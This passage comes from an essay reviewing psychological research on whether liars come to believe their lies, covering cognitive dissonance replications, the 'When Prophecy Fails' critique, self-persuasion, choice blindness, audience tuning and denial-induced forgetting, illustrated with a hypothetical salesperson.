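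Critics also suggested that students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, that the essays were too long, or that a short filler task before the essay had made it seem unimportant. Sleegers and colleagues answered that blaming the pandemic should have wiped out the effect of the essay as well. Their answer about the filler task is the most relevant to lying. People are nearly always doing something else before they lie, so if a few minutes of an unrelated task could remove dissonance, dissonance would hardly ever occur in ordinary life.

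They then reviewed 104 earlier experiments that had varied choice and used an essay. The groups had about 17 people on average, with a median of 13.5. No researchers had registered their plans in advance, and only two of the experiments had public data. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (an effect size of about 0.43), and none of the 104 had that many.

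With 14 people per group, a real effect of 0.43 would reach statistical significance only about one time in five, because the difference in the sample would have to be at least 0.78. If journals mostly published significant results, the average published effect would be close to 0.8 even if the true effect were far smaller, and one of the meta-analyses did find 0.81. This doesn't show that the true effect is zero, but it does make a hundred consistent small studies much weaker evidence than they appear.

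Sleegers and colleagues seem right to conclude that one standard way of producing cognitive dissonance is unreliable, without claiming to have disproved the theory. The replication varied choice, not payment, so it didn't directly test the 1959 result. But that result still rests on 60 students, and the theory predicted it with the same reasoning that failed for choice. Choice might also matter more in individualistic countries. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to test this with the replication's data, though the agreement between laboratories makes a large difference unlikely.

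### The prophecy that failed

Festinger had earlier drawn support for his ideas from outside the laboratory. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which he wrote with Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would destroy much of North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, the group had avoided publicity before that date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and committed members became more eager than ever to win converts.

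Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argued from newly opened files in Festinger's papers that this account is false and that the researchers knew it. Martin and her followers had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her chief followers, had sent letters about the prophecy to editors, and at least one magazine published them. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken himself recorded "a great deal of proselytizing" in his notes.

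Kelly also found that the book treated similar events differently. In early December a man came to sell Martin cemetery plots, and she and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The book cited this as one sign that the group was making little effort to recruit. On 18 December Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for about an hour and a half, and the book cited this as evidence that the group had become eager for converts.

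The researchers' interference is more damaging. Members regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed and urged him to keep faith, and Riecken came back announcing that his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message saying that the flood had been called off. A person's belief is more likely to survive a failed prophecy if a trusted authority publicly reaffirms it an hour later, so the case is weak evidence of what Martin would have done on her own.

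Kelly's evidence is weaker on what the members privately believed afterwards. The group did dissolve, Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up in person, and none of the 24 later volumes of her teachings promotes the prophecy. But she might have told the magazine this to save face, and left the prophecy out of her teachings from embarrassment. She and Laughead also kept believing in messages from space. Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted instead of their bodies, the kind of adjustment Festinger's theory would predict, even though it won no converts.

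The case also did not involve lying by Martin, who seems to have been sincere when she made the prediction. Events contradicted her, not her own words. The researchers were the ones knowingly saying false things in that house. One of them invented a dream about a flood and later pretended to write down messages from extraterrestrials. They had a clear outside reason for doing so, and there is no sign that they came to believe any of it. Riecken noted that he could have taken over the movement if he had had a message to bring, which suggests he knew he was acting.

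The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* combines this challenge with studies of military service and of hazing, the unpleasant rituals by which student fraternities admit new members. It argues that people forced into the army don't come to justify it, that hazing doesn't make fraternities more united, and that most cults don't survive failed prophecies. It concludes that induced compliance is fragile and depends on context.

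Conscription, however, is a poor test. The law gives conscripts a strong outside reason to serve, so on Festinger's account they should feel little pressure to approve of the army. Hazing is closer to a free choice, but students who endure it don't have to say anything they disbelieve, so it tests the related idea that people value what they have suffered for. These studies count more against the loose idea that people come to like whatever they go along with than against the claim that liars who lack a good reason for lying move toward believing their lie.

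### Liars who know why they lied

Most people who lie for a living have a good reason to do so. A salesperson earns commission, a spokesman keeps his job, and a fraudster gets money. On Festinger's theory, these liars should believe their lies the least, because they can explain what they said by what they gained. The students who were paid $20 to lie in the 1959 experiment fit this prediction, since their opinion of the tasks was almost the same as that of students who had told no lie.

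According to the theory, a liar's beliefs are more likely to change when she says more than she has to. Suppose the salesperson's manager requires her to call the machine reliable, and she adds that she would buy one for her own mother. The commission explains the first claim but not really the second, which earned her nothing extra. Small, unnecessary embellishments should trouble her more than the script does, and she should be more likely to come to believe them. No experiment discussed here has tested this prediction.

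Even a liar who feels uncomfortable doesn't have to change her belief. She can tell herself that all salespeople exaggerate, that customers expect it, or that her manager is responsible. Dissonance researchers have reported people playing down the importance of what they did and denying responsibility for it, and either would let her go on thinking 60 while saying 90. This makes the theory hard to test, as Sleegers and colleagues complain, because when people don't change their minds, it's always possible that they reduced the discomfort in another way.

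In the large replication, students who wrote the essay because an experimenter told them to moved just as far toward the policy as students who had chosen to write it. So a sufficient outside reason, such as good pay, may not protect a liar's beliefs. But an experimenter's instruction is a much weaker reason than a salary, and the students were not lying. The committee had supposedly asked for arguments regardless of what they thought, so nobody could take the essay for their real opinion. Of these experiments, only the one from 1959 had people tell a listener in person something they didn't believe.

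Most of the evidence also concerns attitudes, such as whether a task was enjoyable or a policy is good. A person can revise these without contradicting anything he remembers. He may remember exactly how long he spent turning pegs and still decide that the task was soothing. The salesperson might come to like the machine, but nothing in these experiments suggests that discomfort would change her memory of the service log.

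## Self-perception and self-persuasion: learning one's view from one's own words

Liars might come to believe their lies without feeling discomfort. In self-perception, a person works out her opinion from what she has said and done. A salesperson who hears herself praise a machine all day concludes that she must like it. In self-persuasion, she thinks up arguments for the machine and finds them convincing.

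### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people often learn what they themselves think the way they learn what others think, by looking at behavior and the possible reasons for it. He applied this to the experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid students $1 or $20 to call dull tasks enjoyable. Bem described one of those students to people who had not taken part and asked them to estimate how much he had liked the tasks. These observers had told no lie and so had no discomfort to relieve, yet they guessed that a student paid $1 had liked the tasks more than one paid $20, which is what Festinger and Carlsmith had found.

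The observers only needed to consider how well the money explained the praise. Suppose an observer thinks that half of all students enjoy the tasks. For $1, perhaps 90% of those who enjoyed them would praise them, but only 30% of those who didn't, so praise raises the chance that a student enjoyed them from 50% to 75%. For $20, the figures might be 95% and 90%, and praise raises the chance only to 51%. (These percentages are invented.)

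Bem's result shows that people can reach the pattern by inference, but it doesn't show that Festinger and Carlsmith's students did. The students had spent an hour with the spools and pegs, which the observers had only heard about. Bem held that people rely on their behaviour mainly when their inner sense of what they think is weak or ambiguous. A salesperson who remembers the service log has a clear idea of what she thinks, and if she also remembers the commission, she can fully explain her pitch. Self-perception theory therefore predicts that her belief won't change.

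Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception and cognitive dissonance explain different cases. People usually find several positions on an issue acceptable, not just their favourite. On their account, people who endorse one of these positions infer their attitude from having done so, while people who endorse a position they reject feel dissonance.

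They tested this by giving some participants something external to blame for any unease. If unease causes attitude change, blaming it on something else should prevent the change. Among participants given something to blame, those who had endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than people who had been given little choice. Those who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed, which suggests that unease did not cause their change. When Ronis and Greenwald criticised the proposal, Fazio and his co-authors replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the results.

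On this account, self-perception applies to exaggeration better than to outright lying. The salesperson privately thinks 60 but might accept 65 as a fair description, and after saying 65 for a month, she could come to believe it. She would reject 90, so saying it should make her uncomfortable instead. But once she believed 65, she might say 70, and reach 90 in small steps. Fazio and his co-authors did not test such a sequence.

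Self-perception theory also relies on choice, since an observer learns little about someone's views from an essay they were told to write. In the 2024 replication, arguing for the policy shifted students' opinions whether or not they had a choice, which suggests that the arguments themselves persuaded them.

### Being convinced by one's own arguments

Janis and King (1954) ran the best-known early experiment on self-persuasion. According to *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), they had people argue for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. People who argued for an estimate were more likely to move toward it than a passive control group, and they were more confident in their opinion.

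Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, listed five possible reasons for such effects. People who argue for a position may pay more attention to the arguments for it, or go looking for them. They may trust an argument more because they thought of it, or come up with arguments that happen to suit them. The fifth is dissonance.

Greenwald suspected that part of the effect occurs before anyone makes an argument. He asked 50 students whether college should offer a general or a specialised education, and told each to expect to write in favour of one. Before writing, they judged whether ten short arguments about the issue were valid. Students who expected to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equal numbers of arguments from each side.

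The students then gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 20 and never wrote anything. Among those who had preferred a general education, students told to argue for a specialised one ended about 3 points closer to it than those told to defend their own view. Among those who had preferred a specialised education, the gap was about 1 point. An earlier version with 66 students found gaps of about 2 points in both groups. Similarly, the debaters in *Self-Persuasion* shifted toward their assigned side before the debate began.

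Greenwald concluded that arguing for the other side changes opinions largely because it stops people from dismissing the other side's arguments. This probably has little effect on a liar who has already weighed the evidence fairly. There are decent arguments for both kinds of education, but the salesperson's service log remains strong evidence however open-minded she becomes.

In *Counter-Attitudinal Advocacy*, Miller and Wozniak (2001) compared people's own arguments with arguments they got from someone else. They had 60 psychology students write essays about subliminal persuasion. Students who wrote up the arguments they found most effective changed their attitudes more than those who outlined the arguments from their lectures. But the first group picked arguments they already found effective, so choosing the arguments may matter more than inventing them.

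*Examining causal components and a mediating process underlying self-generated health arguments* (2013) comes closer to separating the two. In its first experiment, 76 students either wrote or read arguments for regular exercise, and the writers rated their arguments more highly (*d* = 0.63). The second experiment, with 107 daily smokers, also varied whether the arguments for quitting matched a smoker's own concerns. The results suggested that people prefer their own arguments because these address their concerns, and that who wrote them makes no difference. A script that addressed the salesperson's worries about washing machines might therefore convince her as much as a pitch she made up.

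The number of arguments also seems to matter. In *Helping made easy*, people who thought of two reasons to help others were more willing to help afterwards than people who thought of ten, probably because two reasons are easier to think of. The salesperson may therefore persuade herself more with two arguments that come easily than with a long pitch that she struggles to put together.

Unlike self-perception, self-persuasion can change the mind of a liar who remembers why she lied. Her motive explains why she looked for arguments, but it doesn't make them any weaker. If she truthfully tells customers that a machine has fewer moving parts than its rivals, she may find this a good reason to trust it, even though she only thought of it to earn commission. If she invents a statistic or a satisfied relative, she knows she made it up and gains no new reason to trust the machine. So the liars most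 likely to persuade themselves are those who build their case from selected facts.

Having an audience may weaken a liar's self-persuasion. In the four studies in *Self-Generated Persuasion*, people arguing for a view they opposed convinced themselves more when that was their goal than when they were trying to convince someone else, as a salesperson does with a customer.

### Defending an answer one never gave

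One way to test whether people infer their opinions from their own words is to change the words without telling them. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, and sometimes handed them the photo of the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. People often failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

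Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did the same with political opinions before a Swedish general election. They secretly altered people's survey answers to make each respondent seem to belong to the opposite political camp, and respondents detected no more than 22% of the alterations.

Strandberg and colleagues then tested whether the changes last. In their first experiment, 140 people at a Swedish university marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter went over four answers with each participant, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half only confirmed their answers, and the other half also explained them. Everyone could correct an answer that looked wrong. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. A second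 experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

In both experiments, people accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. Of the accepted answers, 73% in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer a few minutes later, and 41% and 47% still were after a week. The share of unaltered answers that changed sides was never more than 17%.

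These figures exaggerate the average effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they had not been confident of their original answer. The software chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all altered answers, including those that people corrected, with unaltered ones avoids this problem. The alterations moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes, but by only about 5 points after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

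Explaining an altered answer seemed to strengthen its effect. The two experiments together imply that people who had only confirmed a false answer moved about 20 points toward it within minutes and were still about 10 points from their original answer a week later. People who had also explained it moved about 30 points and were still about 20 points away after a week. Strandberg and colleagues concluded that giving reasons adds considerably to the change.

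However, this comparison covers only the people who accepted the false answers. Those who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of the false ones, so those who still accepted them may have held weaker views already. Among all altered answers, having to explain them added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about a false answer they had accepted didn't move significantly further either. But in the first experiment, people's initial confidence did not predict how far they moved, which is some evidence against weaker views accounting for the difference.

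The effect on voting also seems to vary. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar procedure in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, unlike in Sweden. Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original opinion may have survived.

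Choice blindness is good evidence that people sometimes infer their opinions from what they seem to have said. But it works on people who have lost track of their own answer, whereas a liar who remembers the truth is more like the participants who noticed and corrected the altered answer. In the two Swedish experiments, these participants moved only about 3 points toward the altered answer in the next few minutes. Unlike a liar, though, they had said aloud that the answer was wrong. Those who spent longer on the false answer before correcting it moved further, so going along with a claim for a while may have some effect even on people who know it isn't theirs.

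### Acting to send oneself a message

In Bem's theory, people act first and then draw conclusions about themselves. If they can foresee those conclusions, they may choose an act partly because of what they will conclude. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call this self-signalling, and the students in their study who gave up money to stand by a guess are an example. Their model builds on earlier work by Bodner and Prelec.

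Suppose the salesperson can buy the washing machine at a staff discount. She doesn't need one, and buying it would leave her $100 worse off. She thinks she is equally likely to be an honest seller or to be only after the commission, and that 80% of honest sellers would buy the machine, compared with 20% of the others. If she takes her own act at face value, buying raises her estimate of the chance that she is honest to 80%, and declining lowers it to 20%. If being sure of her honesty is worth $200 to her, the 60-point difference is worth $120, so she buys the machine.

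But she may realise that dishonest sellers also buy the machine to reassure themselves. If 60% of them do, buying raises the chance that she is honest only to 57%, while declining lowers it to 33%. The difference is now worth about $48, and she no longer buys. If the machine had cost her only $30 more than it was worth to her, she would still have bought it, just to avoid the bad news of declining. (All these figures are invented.)

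Self-signalling therefore predicts that a liar who remembers being paid for her pitch learns nothing from it. She can convince herself only through acts that the commission doesn't explain, such as buying the machine or recommending it to her sister. McKay and colleagues point out that if such acts do convince her that she is honest, she can then deceive customers without guilt. On their account, she deceives herself to think well of herself, and deceiving others more easily is a side benefit. Trivers's theory instead treats deceiving others as the purpose of self-deception and thinking well of oneself as the side benefit.

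Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, asked people to track dots on a screen as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values. As with motivated reasoning, remembering an exact figure should make it harder for the salesperson to deceive herself.

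Remembering the reason for an act doesn't always protect people from self-deception, though. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, 36 people scored well on a test that came with the answers. They then looked over a second test, which had no answers, and overestimated how well they would do on it (*d* = 0.73). They must have known that they had been given the answers to the first test, yet they seem to have treated their score as a sign of ability. A control group that never had the answers made no such error. The cheaters were still too optimistic about the third test (*d* = 0.35). Only after doing worse than they expected twice did they make predictions, for the fourth test, that were not significantly too high. The salesperson doesn't have to repair the machines she sells, so she may wait much longer for such a correction.

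## The saying-is-believing effect: fitting a message to its audience

The salesperson also adjusts her pitch to fit the view she thinks each customer holds. If a customer says he has always liked this brand, she dwells on the solid door, and if he grumbles about the price, she may agree that the controls look cheap. Psychologists call this audience tuning. Unlike the students in the dissonance experiments, she doesn't have to say anything false or argue against her own view, but the adjusted message can still change what she remembers.

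Higgins and Rholes demonstrated what they called the saying-is-believing effect in a 1978 experiment. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the experiment and builds on it. Students read a short essay about a man whose behaviour they could see in a good or bad light. For example, he rarely changed his mind, which might make him persistent or stubborn. They then had to describe him, without giving his name, to someone who supposedly knew him and would try to identify him from the description. The experimenter mentioned that this reader liked or disliked him. Students wrote kinder descriptions for a reader who liked the man. When they later tried to recall the original essay, their memories were skewed in the same direction as their descriptions, even when the researchers first asked them to recall it two weeks later.

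Some of Higgins and Rholes's students knew the reader's opinion and expected to write to him but never did, and their recall showed no bias. Two studies from the 1950s had seemed to show that people's memory of a text shifts as soon as they know the views of an audience they expect to address. Greenwald's students changed their opinions about education merely because they expected to write an essay. He measured opinions, not memory, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that a speaker's memory is harder to shift than her opinion.

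### Labels, rehearsal or a shared truth

One explanation is that the student labels the behaviour by writing the message. A student who has called the man stubborn remembers that word and reconstructs the essay from it. Another is selective rehearsal, in which the student goes over the unflattering details while writing and neglects the others, so the unflattering ones come to mind more easily later. In both explanations the writing causes the effect, so what happens afterwards should make little difference.

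Higgins later proposed that speakers adopt the audience's view as a shared truth, which he called a shared reality. The idea goes back to experiments from the 1930s in which Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary but seemed to move. Each group settled on its own estimate, and people kept to it when they later judged alone. Leon Festinger argued in 1950 that people depend on others in this way mostly when they can't check an opinion against physical evidence. On Higgins's account, a speaker's memory should follow her message only if she thinks she and her audience have arrived at a sound view.

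To test this, Echterhoff and colleagues first had 65 students in Cologne describe a man called Michael to a fellow volunteer called Armin, who had to recognise him among 30 people. Two coders who didn't know each student's group rated the tone of the descriptions from −5 to +5. The average was +1.00 when Armin liked Michael and −0.86 when he disliked him. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told some students that Armin had recognised Michael and others that he had not, and everyone then tried to recall the original essay about Michael. In a second experiment, Armin was either a student at the same university or a trainee hairdresser, and students weren't told whether he had recognised Michael. Students in a pilot study had felt little in common with trainee hairdressers. The third experiment, with 127 students, varied both Armin's group and whether he had reportedly recognised Michael.

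| Experiment | Armin | Told that he had | Tone of recall, Armin liked Michael | Tone of recall, Armin disliked Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | volunteer | succeeded | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | volunteer | failed | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | student | (nothing) | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | hairdresser | (nothing) | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | student | succeeded | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
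| 3 | student | failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| 3 | hairdresser | succeeded | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | hairdresser | failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

In the first experiment, only the students who heard that Armin had succeeded remembered a slanted essay. Neither labelling nor rehearsal can explain this difference, because both groups had slanted their descriptions to about the same degree before they got the feedback. Students who learned that their description had failed recalled an essay that was, on average, as neutral as the real one, which suggests that the slanted message had not replaced the original in memory.

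Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the opposite. A student who freely slanted a description and then learns that it misled Armin has caused a bad outcome, which should increase her discomfort and push her memory further toward what she wrote. Self-perception theory doesn't explain the result either. If people infer their views from what they freely chose to say, later news shouldn't change the inference, because it can't make the choice less free.

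The evidence that Armin's identity mattered is weaker. In the second experiment, the students also slanted their descriptions less for the hairdresser, by 2.2 points instead of 3.2, though this difference could be due to chance. In the third, the bias was not reliably smaller with the hairdresser than with the student. Echterhoff and colleagues count this as a replication because the bias was statistically significant for the student and not for the hairdresser. But a significant result and a nonsignificant one may not differ reliably from each other.

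They also asked students whether one could trust Armin's judgement of others. Students who trusted him more showed more bias, and trust statistically explained part of the feedback's effect. In the third experiment, the correlation between the tone of the description and the tone of recall was 0.44 among the students who trusted him most and 0.01 among those who trusted him least. Trust was not randomly assigned, though, and someone who fails to recognise an acquaintance is obviously a worse judge of people. Students who heard of a failure may also have concluded that their own description was poor and tried harder to remember the essay.

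### Learning from someone who knows him

Much of this could be sensible. Armin had met Michael and the students had not, so his opinion told them something. Suppose that the essay leaves a student undecided between persistent and stubborn, and that an acquaintance judges such things correctly 70% of the time. Learning that Armin likes Michael should then raise her confidence in the kinder reading from 50% to 70%. If Armin turns out not to recognise his own acquaintance, she should trust his judgement less, and her confidence should fall back toward 50%. (These percentages are invented.)

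The same reasoning fits *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2017), in which Germans wrote to a Turkish audience. The memory bias is usually weaker when the audience belongs to another group, but it appeared when the person described was also Turkish, and the audience therefore presumably knew more about him. It also appeared when the audience was three Turks who held the same opinion. If each were right only 60% of the time and they judged independently, their agreement would justify 77% confidence in that opinion.

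Learning alone doesn't fully explain the effect, because the students in 1978 who never wrote their message had also learned the reader's opinion, and their memory didn't shift. Perhaps people don't combine an ambiguous essay with someone else's opinion until they have to write a single account of it. Either way, the effect is not a clear example of self-deception, because the evidence about Michael doesn't contradict the reader's opinion and people need no motive to believe someone who knows him.

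Wanting certainty does seem to matter. In *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010) gave students false feedback about how good they were at judging people. Only the students whose feedback left them in need of certainty adjusted their descriptions to the reader. They then had a more confident view of the man they described, and their memory matched their description. *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!* reports a similar pattern for liking. Only people who had a partner they wanted to talk to adjusted their message and later showed the bias. In both experiments, though, the comparison group hadn't slanted its messages, so its members had little to be biased by. The results are therefore better evidence of when people adjust a message than of when they believe it.

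### Pandering for pay

Speakers who adjust a message for an ulterior reason are closer to the salesperson. Kopietz and colleagues report that in experiments published in 2008, Echterhoff, Higgins and others found the memory bias when people adjusted their message to reach a common view with the audience, but not when they did so to earn a reward from the audience or to be polite. Differences in how much speakers rehearsed the essay, how accurately they remembered it, or how well they could tell it from their own message did not explain the result.

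In their first experiment, Kopietz and colleagues explicitly told some of 156 students to describe Michael in a way that suited the reader. The others received no such instruction, though people in this kind of experiment usually slant the description anyway. The bias appeared only among the students who had not been instructed.

The bias appeared even in the students who learned the reader's opinion only after they had read the essay. This matters for liars, who know the facts before they meet the customer. In a pilot study of 37 students, all of whom learned the reader's opinion afterwards, the effect on memory was large (*d* = 1.24). So learning the reader's opinion can change how a speaker remembers something she has already read, at least if the text was ambiguous.

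If these results hold, a speaker who knowingly panders should keep an accurate memory, while one who wants to agree with her listener risks coming to believe her own message. Festinger's theory also predicts that people are less likely to believe what they say when they are paid to say it. The Munich contestants seem to contradict this, since they became more confident in private when they could win money. But they were guessing at a rank they didn't know, whereas the students who wrote for a reward were recalling a text they had read. The contestants also had to win over employers who might doubt them. On Trivers's theory, a speaker gains little by believing what her listener already believes, because the listener has little reason to look for signs of lying.

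The protection may also be incomplete. Echterhoff and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Alexander Todorov explicitly told some people to suit their description of a man to the audience. Their impression of him was not biased, but their memory of the essay was. This conflicts with the results for students under orders, and it suggests that people may discount their own words when they form an opinion but still draw on them when they recall the facts.

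A low opinion of the listener may not protect a speaker from this bias for long either. In the third Cologne experiment, students who heard that the hairdresser had recognised Michael trusted the hairdresser's judgement as much as a fellow student's. Their recall then showed some bias, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Similarly, a salesperson who thinks her customers know nothing about washing machines might start to take their opinions seriously once a few come back satisfied. That would be reasonable if their machines had run for years, but much less so if they had only liked how the machines looked in the shop.

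### Two audiences, and attempts to repeat the effect

Most people who mislead others for a living speak to listeners with different views. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 Columbia students describe a man called James to two people, one who supposedly liked him and one who supposedly disliked him. The students slanted each message to suit its reader. They then learned that one reader had recognised James and the other had not. Their recall was more positive when the reader who liked James had recognised him (an average tone of 0.66) than when the reader who disliked him had (−0.01). The order in which they wrote the messages made no clear difference.

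That gap is an effect size of about 0.43, roughly a third of what Echterhoff and colleagues found in Cologne. The design may explain some of the difference, because students had written one message in each direction and the text about James contained plainly good and plainly bad passages alongside the ambiguous ones. But the Cologne groups had only about 16 people each, so the early estimates may be too high, as they probably were for induced compliance.

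The tone of the message a student had written to the successful reader didn't explain the bias in her recall. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that two opposite messages cancel out, so people adopt the view of the reader they trust. But they didn't measure trust, and they acknowledge that the news of one reader's success may merely have brought his opinion to mind. Either way, saying-is-believing is an odd name for this effect, since every student had written both messages and seems to have believed whichever reader proved right.

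After a week, 109 of the students recalled the text again, and the bias was gone. This result isn't conclusive, because a test with that many people would miss an effect of the original size about four times in ten, but it contrasts with the two-week effect reported in 1978. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that a bias may last if the relationship with the listener continues, a possibility nobody had tested in their design.

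Researchers in China have found the basic effect more than once. In *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021) had 39 students write about a character from the "rich second generation", the children of wealthy families, whom many Chinese people regard as arrogant spendthrifts. The students adjusted everything they wrote to the reader's opinion, but their memory was biased only for the passages that touched on the stereotype. The gap for the neutral passages, about 1 point, may have been too small to detect with so few people. A second experiment found the bias only when students wrote to someone they wanted to talk to.

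Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, had 70 students in Tianjin describe one person by typing and another face to face. The students' descriptions and recall both followed the listener's opinion of the person. When the listener disliked the person, recall was more slanted after typing, and when the listener liked the person, it was more slanted after a conversation. Yin and Liu attribute this to the anonymity of writing online, but the face-to-face listeners could also nod or frown, which typing doesn't allow. They measured slant as distance from zero in either direction, so a student whose recall leaned against the listener's opinion counted as biased too. The listener's opinion accounted for 89% of the differences in recall that they set out to explain, an implausibly large share for an experiment of this kind. Scores on questionnaires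 meant to measure shared reality did not explain the difference between typing and talking.

The study that most resembled selling gave the least support for a change in memory. In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) had 57 Japanese students read customer reviews that were ambiguous about a laptop's design, price, performance and quality. The students then described the laptop to a group of six people who had praised or criticised it. Those who saw the six as a close-knit group and trusted their judgement described the laptop in line with the group's opinion, and their own impressions shifted the same way. But the study found no reliable bias in the students' memory of the reviews. The two people who rated the students' recall agreed only moderately, which could have hidden a small effect. Students also rated their trust at the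 end, so some may have trusted the group because they had come to agree with it.

### When the speaker knows more than the listener

The speakers in these experiments were not lying, because they chose between two fair readings of an ambiguous text. The listener also supposedly knew more about the person or product than they did, whereas most liars know more than their listeners. A salesperson who has read the service log learns nothing about a machine's pump from the enthusiasm of a customer who hasn't. By Festinger's reasoning, she also has little need for his opinion, because she can check it against the log. The effect should therefore be weak for the figure of 60 and stronger for questions the log doesn't settle, such as whether 40 repairs in 100 is bad for a cheap machine.

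Her colleagues and managers are more likely to change her mind than her customers are. If her manager has sold appliances for twenty years and calls the machine a good one, she has reason to respect his judgement and probably wants to get on with him. When she reports the month's complaints to him, she may call them teething troubles because he sees them that way, and later remember them that way. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment closer to this case, in which people watched an ambiguous video of an incident and described it to another witness whose view of the suspect they knew. The participants' memory of the video, and the penalty they thought the suspect deserved, shifted toward that witness's view. But nobody in these experiments had to describe facts that plainly contradicted the listener, as the salesperson would if her manager insisted that the machine hardly ever broke down.

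## How lying alters the liar's memory

Liars deny something that happened or describe something that didn't, unlike speakers who tune a message to an audience. Suppose a salesperson tells customers about an invented Mrs Keller, whose washing machine has run for nine years without a repair. After telling the story for months, the salesperson may find it hard to say whether she once met someone like Mrs Keller.

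### Where a memory came from

She has to work out where the memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. According to a theory Johnson and colleagues published in 1993, people infer the source from what the memory is like. Memories of real events tend to contain sights, sounds, feelings and a setting, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. If the salesperson pictures Mrs Keller's kitchen and adds a barking dog when a customer asks a question, the story comes to resemble a real memory. She may take it for one if she has also forgotten making it up.

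Judging by vividness works well for people who seldom invent things. Suppose that 80% of the salesperson's real memories of customers are vivid, and so are 60% of the stories she has made up and often retold. If one in ten of her customer stories is invented, she will be wrong about 8% of the vivid ones when she assumes they are real. If half are invented, she will be wrong about 43% of them. (These figures are also made up.)

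Under the same theory, however, lying might also help people keep track of the truth, because making up a convincing story takes effort and they may remember that effort. Whether a lie later passes for a memory should depend on how much detail the liar invented, how hard they worked on it and how long ago they made it up.

Otgaar and Baker (2018), in *When lying changes memory for the truth*, argued that the effect on memory also depends on the type of lie. In their framework, denying an event takes little mental effort and leads people to forget, while making one up takes a lot of effort and adds false details to memory. *Feigning Amnesia Moderately Impairs Memory for a Mock Crime Video* places pretended memory loss between the two, because some pretenders only withhold information while others also invent some.

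### Denying that something happened

Otgaar and Baker expected people who deny an event to forget it because they don't go over it in their minds. In an early experiment, Vieira and Lane (2013) showed people pictures of objects and then had them tell the truth about an object, deny having seen it or describe it. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) report in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* that participants later forgot having made some of their false denials. *The impact of lying about a traumatic virtual reality experience on memory* reports that 48 hours later, participants recalled the pictures less well when they had denied seeing objects they had seen than when they had described objects they had not seen.

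In a later experiment, children aged 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 and adults watched a video. Some then had to deny the details an interviewer asked about, while others answered honestly. A week later, everyone answered truthfully. According to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, the deniers were more likely to claim mistakenly that they had never discussed certain details with the interviewer. The effect was stronger in the younger children. Researchers have since found this denial-induced forgetting with pictures, virtual reality and everyday actions.

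People who lie by denying something tend to forget the conversation rather than the event. A salesperson who tells a customer that the pump never breaks might sincerely tell her manager a week later that nobody has asked about the pump, while still knowing that it breaks. This does not fit well with Otgaar and Baker's explanation, because someone who stops going over an event should forget the event. A simpler possibility is that an honest answer takes longer than a "no" and leaves more of a conversation to remember.

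Denying an event sometimes damages memory of the event itself. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people recalled details less well after denying them four times than after denying them once. *Research on the Effects of Lying on Memory* concludes that this loss seems to occur when denying takes a lot of emotional involvement or mental effort.

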